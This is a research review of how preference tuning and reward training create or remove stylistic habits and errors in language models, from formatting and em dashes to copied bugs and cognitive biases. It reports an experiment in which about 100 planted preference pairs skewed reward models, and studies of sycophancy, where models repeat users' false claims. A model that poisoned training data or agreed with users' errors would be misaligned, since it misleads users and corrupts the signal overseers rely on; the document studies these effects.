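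Each reward model was tested on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. Without planted pairs in the training data, the list version won 51% of the time. It won 71.5% of the time when planted pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs, and 77.5% at 0.7%. The bold version's win rate rose from 57.5% without planted pairs to 88% at 0.7%. These percentages count how often the formatted answer scored higher, regardless of the margin, so they can't be used directly in the odds rule.

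Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers for DPO. Tuning increased the models' use of bold text and lists, with a larger increase for whichever format the reward model favoured. Both increased even when the reward model had been trained without planted pairs. Tuning may therefore still increase a formatting habit that has been removed from the preference data, perhaps because the reward model was built from a chat model that already favoured such formatting.

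The habits grew further when training ran in rounds, with the reward model scoring new answers from the updated model each time. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used the formatting about as much as a model trained once on 60,000, and later rounds increased its use further. PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, also produced more of it than one-off DPO. The researchers attribute this to adding a list being easier than improving an answer, so a model repeatedly trained for higher scores soon learns to add lists.

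This is the strongest evidence that preference tuning can create stylistic drift by itself. A hundred pairs among 71,600 were enough to cause it, and so few would be hard to notice in an ordinary dataset.

In *Textual Aesthetics in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write tidier text. GPT-4o revised the chosen answers in UltraFeedback for readability and layout, and judged that only 5,858 of 61,135 needed no change. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 models to prefer the revised answer to the original, and the original to the rejected one. GPT-4o rated the larger model's text as better looking than that of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but GPT-4o was likely to favor the style of its own revisions. The polishing also made some answers wordy and "less natural or human-like", and the team removed those whose length had changed most.

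### Typos from one stage to the next

Nobody appears to have published typo counts for successive checkpoints of the same model, and the planted-habit experiments do not include misspellings. Any claim about how preference tuning affects typos therefore rests on indirect evidence.

In a quality check by Anand and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared base and tuned continuations of 50 openings for fluency, with instructions to penalise grammatical errors, missing words and garbled text. It preferred the tuned version about 94% of the time. This is consistent with fewer surface errors after tuning, but repetition and incoherence, which are common in base models' text, also lowered the fluency score.

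Gude and colleagues ran every sentence through a parser built on a hand-written grammar, which aims to accept all well-formed English sentences and reject the rest. It failed on 2.3 to 3.6% of the base models' sentences, 1.5 to 2.1% of the tuned models', and 5 to 7% of the New York Times's. The Times rate is higher because professional journalists write sentences that are harder to parse, not because they make more mistakes than a small language model, so the tuned models' lower rate doesn't by itself show that they make fewer errors. In many cases the parser ran out of time or memory. If the failure rates include all such cases, excluding them leaves 1.2 to 1.9% for the base models and 1.1 to 1.3% for the tuned ones, a very small difference. Sampling only from the 50 most probable tokens would also have hidden rarer errors.

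Both results suggest that typos become rarer between the base model and the finished assistant, or at least provide no evidence that they become more common. In recent models, most of the fall probably happens during SFT, because the example answers come largely from other models, whose text contains few typos. Training on millions of these answers should lower the error rate before preference tuning begins. DPO would then have few typos left to remove, just as it had little variety left to remove in Olmo 3's Think line. Preference tuning may have removed more typos when contractors wrote the SFT examples, as they did for InstructGPT.

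A direct test would take little compute because the checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are public. Researchers would give each checkpoint the same prompts, sample at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, and count misspellings. Suppose the SFT model misspells one word in 1,000 and DPO halves the rate. In 100,000 words from each model, or about 250 answers of 400 words, the expected counts are 100 and 50. The log-likelihood score is 17, above the threshold of 3.84. If the SFT model misspells only one word in 10,000, the expected counts are 10 and 5, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the test would need about a million words from each model.

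Adding misspellings to a small share of the chosen answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with lists, would test whether preference tuning can bring typos back after SFT has nearly removed them.

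## Verbal habits traced in deployed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release checkpoints of their commercial models. Outsiders can count how often a habit appears in the finished models' answers and guess at its cause, but only the developer can check the guess against its training records. In April 2026 OpenAI published such a check for one habit, frequent mentions of goblins.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

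OpenAI began its investigation in November 2025, when users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was too familiar in conversation. Staff listed verbal tics to check, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It gave no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

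Mentions of goblins rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which responses they occurred in. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One of these, Nerdy, had a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) that called for playful language and warned against self-seriousness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

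The prompt explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors without any change to its parameters. It doesn't readily explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that personality training was strengthening the habit.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out for scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

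This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

Reusing a model's outputs as training data could then reinforce the habit. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the rewarded answers overuse the word "goblin", the examples do too, and the next round of training makes the word even more likely. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics of the same kind, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

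OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap, and published a command that lets users remove it.

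### How far the goblin evidence goes

The 175% rise alone would prove little about training, since more people might have asked for fantasy stories that month, for instance. The audit rules out this kind of explanation because it compares answers to the same task. It also examines the reward directly, whereas someone who counts words in the output has to infer it. OpenAI could also watch the word become more common during training.

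OpenAI did not report the most direct test, repeating the training without the Nerdy reward to see whether mentions of goblins still increased, so some of its causal explanation is inference. For example, the equal growth with and without the Nerdy prompt fits a habit that transferred completely, because under the odds rule a reward that affected both settings equally would multiply the odds of a goblin by the same factor in each. The result would fit equally well if a second reward, or some batch of training data, had encouraged goblins everywhere. OpenAI's explanation is more likely because its audit singled out the Nerdy reward, but the audit doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from elsewhere.

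The 76.2% figure also counts datasets regardless of how much the scores differ, so nobody can use it to calculate how large a rise to expect.

Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but removing a system prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the drop confirms only that the prompt mattered. The later rise in GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence about training, but OpenAI's account does not establish whether it happened because the SFT examples passed on the habit or because the Nerdy reward was still in use during GPT-5.5's training.

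OpenAI built the reward to produce a personality, and the score was not a direct tally of user ratings, so the case also doesn't prove that people enjoy goblins. The company doesn't explain how it calculated the score, which could have come from another language model given a description of the personality. The goblins are strong evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit nobody asked for, and that the habit can spread well beyond the setting where the reward was applied, but they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning based on human choices.

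### The em dash

No developer has published a comparable audit of the em dash, another supposed sign of AI writing. Freeburg (2026) proposes in *The Last Fingerprint* that the habit comes from Markdown, a notation that formats plain text with symbols, such as asterisks for bold type and hyphens for list items. GitHub, Stack Overflow and many other sites use Markdown, so models are trained on a lot of text in which some kind of dash separates one unit from the next. When a user asks for ordinary prose, the model drops headings and bullet points but can keep em dashes, because they are also normal punctuation. On this account, RLHF then strengthens or weakens the tendency, depending on the company.

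Freeburg asked twelve tuned models from five companies for essays of 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to avoid all Markdown formatting. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold text from every model's essays. For four of the models, Freeburg ran a further test with a third version of the prompt, which also forbade em dashes by name:

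| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes also forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 kept using dashes when it had to avoid Markdown, which fits the theory because dashes are acceptable in prose. But dashes nearly disappeared from Claude's essays, and that would fit the theory too, because a model that treats dashes as a kind of formatting should drop them along with other formatting. It is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the theory. Freeburg concedes a version of this problem, since the theory can explain heavy use of dashes as RLHF amplifying the tendency and light use as RLHF suppressing it.

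In the only comparison of a model before and after tuning, the tuned version used fewer em dashes, contrary to the popular view that RLHF introduces them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version wrote none in 9,241. This test is weak on its own, because if both versions had the same underlying rate, all four dashes would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time. But the tuned model also wrote none in roughly 20,000 words of the main experiment, so the decrease is probably real. The result may well be different for GPT-4.1 or Claude, the models that prompted the complaints, but outsiders can't run the comparison on them because their base models aren't public.

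Freeburg discusses two rival explanations for models' heavy use of dashes, neither of which anyone has tested properly. The writer Sean Goedecke has suggested that models learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books, written when dashes were most popular. Alternatively, raters may think that dashes make prose sound educated. Freeburg also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of dashes in response to user preference. If so, some of the dashes were intentional and don't count as stylistic drift.

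How much models overuse the em dash depends on the human writing they are compared with. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. Eight of the twelve models exceeded that average in the unrestricted condition, but none reached the top of the range. Genre also matters, as GPT-4o used 4.12 dashes per 1,000 words in its essays, while Gude and colleagues found very few in its news writing.

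### "Not X but Y"

The construction in "The Wall is not a barrier. It is a statement" has a similar reputation. The speaker rejects one description and replaces it with a grander one. Rhetoricians call this kind of self-correction epanorthosis, and Cicero used it in the Roman Senate. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) measured how often three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) used the construction in several genres, and compared the results with human writing in the same genres. The prompts were neutral and did not mention rhetoric.

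| Genre | People, uses per 10,000 words | Claude models, uses per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In speeches, the models used the construction more than twice as often as people did. Most of the excess came from the two larger models, Sonnet (a rate of 37) and Opus (46), while Haiku matched the human speakers at 15. In informal answers, the models used it about a sixth as often as people did.

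Only two differences reached conventional significance, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. Boggia tested seven genres, and seven such tests have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result even if there is no real difference. The human speeches were also by people such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so the speech comparison mixes differences between people and models with differences between centuries.

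The counting program's errors are a bigger problem. Boggia checked an Italian version against texts that two people had labelled by hand. Of the passages it flagged, 82% of those by models contained a real correction, but only 17% of those by people did, because people often use "not" and "but" for plain contrast. If the English program makes errors at similar rates, the human figures in the table contain far more false alarms than the models' figures. Removing them would leave about 2.5 corrections per 10,000 words in human speeches and 27.5 in the models' speeches, a ratio of 11 instead of 2.2. In informal answers, the rates would be about 1.4 and 1.1, and the models' apparent underuse would nearly disappear.

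This adjustment is rough because it leaves out the corrections that the program missed, uses error rates from another language, and relies on only 26 labelled passages written by models. But it makes the finding of overuse in speeches look more secure and the finding of underuse in informal writing look much less secure.

Boggia suspects that RLHF is probably the decisive cause, because raters like answers that sound confident. The essay presents this as an inference from research on single words such as "delve". It includes no base model, and its three models share one developer's training pipeline. Peng and colleagues' survey of open models counts against any simple version of the idea, since most of those models used the Mandarin equivalent less often than people do, even though some had been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

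Boggia also tried to train the habit out of a model. DPO on 570 pairs of Italian texts rewarded a plain version over one with the construction. The model learned to tell the training pairs apart, yet in new texts its use of the construction rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. In a second attempt, supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the human rates of about 12 to 14. The two attempts differed in the amount of data and other settings, so they don't establish that DPO is the weaker method. But the DPO result shows that preference pairs can fail to move a habit in the intended direction, so it is risky to infer raters' tastes from a finished model's style.

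### Constructions that make prose hard to read

Some readers have recently complained that whole sentences are oddly dense. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), long stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), clauses that omit an optional "that", and lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one (a conversation "is eating its own tail"). They also measured the distance between words that depend on each other and the share of neighbouring word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection.

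The comparison covered chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine large recent models, and essays or chats from five smaller checkpoints. The human texts were film and television subtitles, StackExchange answers and American school students' essays. All nine large models used inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take living ones more often than people did, and they used more rare word combinations. In conversation, most of the models also used more stacked nouns, longer dependencies and more clauses without "that".

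The subtitles are a poor match for chatbot answers because film dialogue consists of short spoken lines. The essays are a better match, since the models and the students had the same assignments. Still, the students were in grades 6 to 12, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between teenage and adult prose.

Clark and colleagues made a second comparison that needed no human writers. They used a separate program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which mostly preserves the meaning but replaces unusual wording with common phrases. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have said the same thing more plainly. Most of the constructions became rarer in the large models' text. Translation presumably smooths out some unusual wording in any author's text, but text from the small Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model changed little, so this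 smoothing can't account for the whole effect.

In the Olmo 3 family, the effect was smallest in the base model and larger in the Instruct model. In the Think model, which was trained to reason at length, it was as large as in the commercial models. Both Instruct and Think went through DPO, so preference tuning alone can't explain why Think's prose is so much denser.

Clark and colleagues suspect a different kind of training, which rewards a model for solving mathematical or programming problems correctly. A program can check the answers, so no reader has to understand the prose. Any pressure to use fewer words can then make the prose denser without lowering the score. RLHF seems a less likely source of this pressure because raters tend to favour longer answers.

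In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. They rewarded the model for getting the event right and penalized length, but the instructions did not mention brevity. Every event had two correct phrasings, and for most constructions one was shorter, often because it left out an optional word.

Without a penalty for straying from the reference model, even a slight length penalty made the model choose the shorter phrasing almost every time. People, by contrast, vary their choice with the context and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. The model also began to drop "that" from constructions it had not seen in training. The preference for shorter forms carried over to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the penalty for straying. With that penalty,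 the model shifted towards short forms more gradually.

So a reward that has no term for style can still change a model's grammar. The experiment can't show that Anthropic or OpenAI used such a length penalty, or that it caused their models' dense prose. Clark and colleagues counted features that make other texts hard to read, but they didn't test how well people understood this text.

Developers can apparently reduce the problem, whatever its cause. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on these measures in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the difference clearly exceeded the uncertainty. The study doesn't establish what Anthropic changed.

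### Swearing and human error

Goblin metaphors, em dashes and "not X but Y" sentences are verbal habits rather than surface errors, and a proofreader would have no reason to correct them. People use all three, but the models use them unusually often or on unusual occasions. The dense constructions are closer to faults because they make reading harder, but they are mostly grammatical, and people use them less than the models do. The excess is therefore unlikely to come from copying human mistakes.

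Swearing is a better candidate for a human imperfection that survives training, since people swear when frustrated and web text contains plenty of it. In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had begun to swear much more often. According to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, the reports roughly coincided with GPT-5.6 Luna becoming the default model for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) dates that change to 6 August. Some users thought ChatGPT was copying their language. A columnist, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, suspected that the cause was an OpenAI guideline that lets the tone of a conversation override the default against swearing, but didn't know whether the increase was deliberate.

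OpenAI declined to comment, and none of these accounts includes swearing rates from before and after the change. New training, new settings and imitation of the user could each produce the same screenshots, so the reports are no use as evidence about preference tuning.

Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) searched for swearing in the reasoning that 102 models wrote before answering, across 200,353 test runs. Only 14 models swore, and GPT-5.6 Luna was not among them. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.2% of runs. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) adds that the final answers were mostly free of swearing. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% of all runs.

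Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, told The Economist that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". Frank suspects that developers now train on harder tasks, where models reach more dead ends and fall back on the frustrated language of their original training text. If Frank is right, a human habit has returned after preference tuning had suppressed it, perhaps because the reward for correct answers does not depend on the tone of the reasoning. But the theory is untested, and at least one of the models usually swore after many steps, so long runs may simply provide more chances to swear. To test it, researchers would have to count the swear words in one model's reasoning on the same tasks at successive checkpoints.

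## Copied mistakes and human-like biases

Models can copy human mistakes from the conversation as well as from their training data, for example when a user supplies faulty code or a false claim.

### Myths and bugs from the training data

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it was probable in the training data. A model that imitates its training data more closely should repeat these falsehoods more often, though it should stop making mistakes like GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123.

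Most of the models in the test were base models, and the sampling program always took the most probable next token. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who answered part of the test with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a vague answer about glass and light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

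Closer imitation of human text would explain why larger models were less truthful on this test, and always choosing the most probable token favours common myths further, as any low temperature does. But the test probably exaggerates the trend. To produce 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. They also counted evasive answers as truthful, which helps small models that say little of substance. When they tested questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions, larger models did better, so the form of the questions can't explain the whole trend.

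InstructGPT and several other models from the same period scored better than the original ones, though still well below the person. Assistant training can therefore make myths less common, but it may also add errors that nobody wrote. In *The Alignment Paradox*, confident wrong answers became more frequent at each stage of tuning and were concentrated on obscure subjects, where a model has little text to copy. In 68% of these cases, the tuned models gave the same invented answer again in ten further samples, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake.

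Public code preserves programmers' common mistakes along with the later corrections. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs that Java developers had since fixed. They gave each model the code leading up to the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the buggy and corrected versions. GPT-4o produced an exact copy of the bug 152 times and of the correction 151 times. Of its lines that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 83% matched the bug exactly.

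Smaller open models copied far fewer bugs, but they also reproduced fewer corrections. CodeLlama, for example, matched 42 bugs and 57 corrections. GPT-4o's high figure therefore seems to come mostly from memorizing more public code, and the experiment can't separate the effects of tuning from those of size. After tuning, GPT-4o was about as likely to produce the bug as the correction in these places. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) similarly reports that the frequency in models' programs of "code smells", which are signs of poor structure rather than outright bugs, correlates highly with their frequency in human programs.

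### Mistakes in the prompt

Training a model to predict the next token can teach it to follow bad text with more bad text, because files with bugs near the top tend to have more bugs further down. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes this effect in the original Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing. The trend across model sizes suggested that making models larger would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

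In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four code models solved 41 to 55% of a set of problems when the prompt included a correct start to the program. They solved 4 to 9% when the prompt included no start, and 0.5 to 3.1% when the start contained a potential bug. In about 90% of the cases examined, the models continued as though the bug weren't there.

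Users of a tuned assistant presumably want working code rather than a continuation of their mistakes. In *Coding in a Bubble?*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested four tuned models on code that was correct in its original setting but wrong in its new one. In one example, a program records each status as a separate bit in a number, and the borrowed code combines two statuses with a plus sign. Adding 1 and 2 gives the right result, but adding 1 and 1 gives 2, which stands for a different status. The program needs "|", which combines the bits without carrying.

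GPT-4o kept the faulty plus sign and gave it a probability of 100%. When the researchers left the operator blank, it filled in the right one. It also corrected a minus sign, which looked wrong even without the surrounding program.

The wider results were similar. The models fixed 50 to 55% of the bugs that depended on the new setting, but wrote correct code in 71 to 72% of the same places when the researchers left a gap there. In a separate comparison, they fixed more of the bugs that were visible within the borrowed code. The researchers read 1,250 failures and found that the model had copied the bug in nearly 60% of them, with an average probability of 0.98 per token. When they asked for an explanation along with the code in 50 further cases, the model still missed the bug in 49.

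Language models had written these bugs, so copying them isn't specifically an imitation of people. The experiment suggests that tuned models often correct obvious mistakes and copy plausible ones. Most typos are obvious, so a tuned model should tend to correct them.

Nobody appears to have tested this by counting how often tuned models copy a user's typos. The nearest evidence is about style. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave eight base models and their tuned versions the start of conversations from radio interviews, film scripts and exercises by learners of English. The models took over one speaker's part. The researchers then measured how closely each reply matched the other speaker's last turn. For length and for common function words, they used

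similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two speakers' values. If one speaker uses 10 words and the other replies with 30, the similarity in length is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5.

The models often matched the other speaker more closely than the original human reply had. Tuned models generally did this less than base models, which brought them closer to human behaviour, but they repeated names more than people did. If typos follow the general pattern, a tuned model is less likely than its base version to repeat the error when a user writes "Its" for "It's". The learners' conversations probably contain real errors, so researchers could use them to check this.

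### A user's mistaken claim

A user might claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and ask for a poem about the view. If the model goes along with the claim, it may be doing so because the user made it, or because it would make the same mistake on its own. To find out which, researchers first have to check how the model answers when the user hasn't made the claim.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a test of whether assistants repeat a user's mistake even when they can give the right answer. The researchers confirmed that each assistant could name the poets of 15 famous poems, then credited the poems to the wrong poets in their prompts. The assistants sometimes repeated the wrong name. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly counts a model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 as sycophantic only if it answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer.

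Agreement with an opinion should be treated separately, because there may be no fact for the model to get wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built conversations in which an assistant first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion. The user then objected, and the model under test either gave way or held its position. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's internal activity when it gave way.

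In Gemma 3 12B, a classifier trained only on factual cases ranked a reply that gave way to the user's opinion above one that didn't 91% of the time, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 61% and 92%, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating a user's error and adopting a user's opinion therefore look like nearly the same behaviour in Gemma but separate behaviours in Llama, so training that reduces one may not reduce the other.

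In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to wrong answers and opposing views, whether these come from the user or are presented as the model's own earlier reply. On problems about shapes in space, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by an average of 39% when the user suggested it and by 37% when it was presented as the model's own. On controversial claims, the models departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time by default, 18% of the time when the user took the opposite side, and 28% of the time when the opposite side appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

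Sycophancy can't easily explain the 28%, since the user had expressed no view. The models seem to follow what is already in the conversation, whoever supplied it, which looks a lot like ordinary next-token imitation. Sycophancy may add to the effect, but a copied error alone doesn't prove that it does.

Smaller open models often repeated the user's exact error. When a user suggested a wrong answer on a graduate-level science quiz and the models answered incorrectly, 35 to 89% of their wrong answers matched the suggestion. Random choice among the three wrong options would match it about 33% of the time, so the 35% figure is not evidence of copying.

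Baez and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF amplified sycophancy. The training experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest that preference tuning can also reduce the copying of errors, provided that the preference data include situations where the user is wrong. They trained three small models and tested them on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, with a wrong suggestion from the user:

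| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with errors planted in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.0% | 15.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.5% | 39.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 64.5% |

The benefit was much smaller on logical questions, where the planted errors slightly lowered Qwen3 4B's average score. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers showed broadly the same contrast. Either method can apparently teach a model to ignore a bad hint, but rarely does so unless the training is designed to.

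*FIGS* (2026) reports that eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic under a standard system prompt. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made most of them more likely to treat users coldly. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), misleading suggestions about probability exercises lowered accuracy in every model configuration tested.

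### Biases from the psychology laboratory

People also make predictable errors when nobody misleads them. Psychologists study these errors with pairs of questions that should get the same answer but often don't, and researchers have adapted many of these pairs for language models. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) lists studies of 38 such biases. Only a few studies compare models before and after tuning.

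Contreras Kallens and colleagues (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared the original GPT-3 with a version tuned on instructions and a version tuned with RLHF. They tested subject-verb agreement, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version answered most like the human participants, including in its mistakes. It was also less certain where people disagreed more.

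Agreement slips, such as "the key to the cabinets are", are surface errors, so this work is unusually direct evidence that RLHF can make a model's grammatical mistakes more human-like. However, only its abstract is public, and it gives no figures. The abstract also describes performance on set tasks, and a model with human-like results on those tasks may still make hardly any agreement errors in its own prose.

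Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three biases of judgement. For the certainty effect, a model first chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. It then chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option has the higher average payout both times ($800 against $750, and $3,200 against $3,000), yet many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score measures this shift:

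score = share choosing the target option in the altered questions − share choosing it in the control questions

If a model takes the $3,000 in 30% of the control questions and in 70% of the altered ones, the score is 0.4. A negative score means the model's choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

In the decoy effect, people choosing between a cheap phone and an expensive one become more likely to buy the expensive one when the shop adds a third phone that is worse than the expensive one in every respect but not worse than the cheap one in every respect. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, people tend to accept the argument "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. Therefore some diamonds are transparent," even though it is invalid. The belief bias score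 measures how much more accurate a model is when common knowledge points to the right verdict than when the argument uses made-up words.

| Bias | GPT-3 base | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
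| Decoy effect, expensive target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy effect, cheap target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias clearly grew with tuning, including in T5, a third model family. The decoy results are less consistent. In T5, tuning strengthened the decoy effect for cheap targets and reversed it for expensive ones.

In the table, only the step from text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF, to text-davinci-003 might isolate the effect of RLHF. The certainty effect nearly tripled at this step, while belief bias grew only a little. The two models may also differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't described.

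The base models' low scores are hard to interpret. The researchers read the tuned models' answers from their text, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, so part of the increase after tuning could come from the difference in method. A model that chooses nearly at random also scores close to zero, since its choices don't respond to the altered wording. Some base models may therefore have scored low only because they couldn't do the task.

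Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether such biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning by swapping instruction data between models. They fine-tuned both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both models' instruction data, with three random seeds for every combination, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar scores than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two common datasets supported this result.

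The finding is about the pattern of biases, so tuning may still change how strong each one is. The original tuned version of T5 showed more of both kinds of belief bias than its base model. The original tuned version of OLMo scored higher than its base model on invalid arguments (0.53, up from 0.00) but lower on valid ones (−0.32, down from 0.04). Both of OLMo's changes would follow if the tuned model answered "invalid" more often when an argument mentioned familiar objects, which isn't the human bias.

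The experiment swapped instruction data, not preference data, so its conclusion applies to supervised fine-tuning. It did not test how preference pairs affect the same biases. "Pretraining" here also covers every other difference between OLMo and T5, including size and architecture.

### Why the findings differ

Other studies found that tuned models were less like people. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and found that earlier GPT models made human-like intuitive errors, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes in the wording of survey questions affect models as they affect people, and found that RLHF models reproduced the human effects poorly.

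These results can all be true, partly because the tasks differ. Raters can reward the right answer to a puzzle, which gives tuning a clear target. When the choice is between a gamble and a certain $3,000, raters wouldn't mark either answer as wrong. They may even prefer the cautious choice, in which case tuning would strengthen the certainty effect. On survey questions about personal opinions, developers may want the model to avoid taking sides, which leaves little chance for people's answering habits to appear.

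Itzhak and colleagues compared the tuned models with their base versions and measured both against the direction that psychological theory predicts, whereas Contreras Kallens and colleagues compared the models with people who did the same tasks. A model can shift in the predicted direction and still match people poorly, for instance by shifting far too much.

A model can make fewer errors overall while making more of the errors that people make. Suppose people miss the 20 hardest questions on a 100-question test. A base model misses 50 questions at random, including about 10 of the hardest 20. After tuning, it misses only 15, but all of them are among the 20 that people miss. A study could conclude that tuning removed errors or that it made the model more human, depending on whether it counted the errors or compared their pattern with people's.

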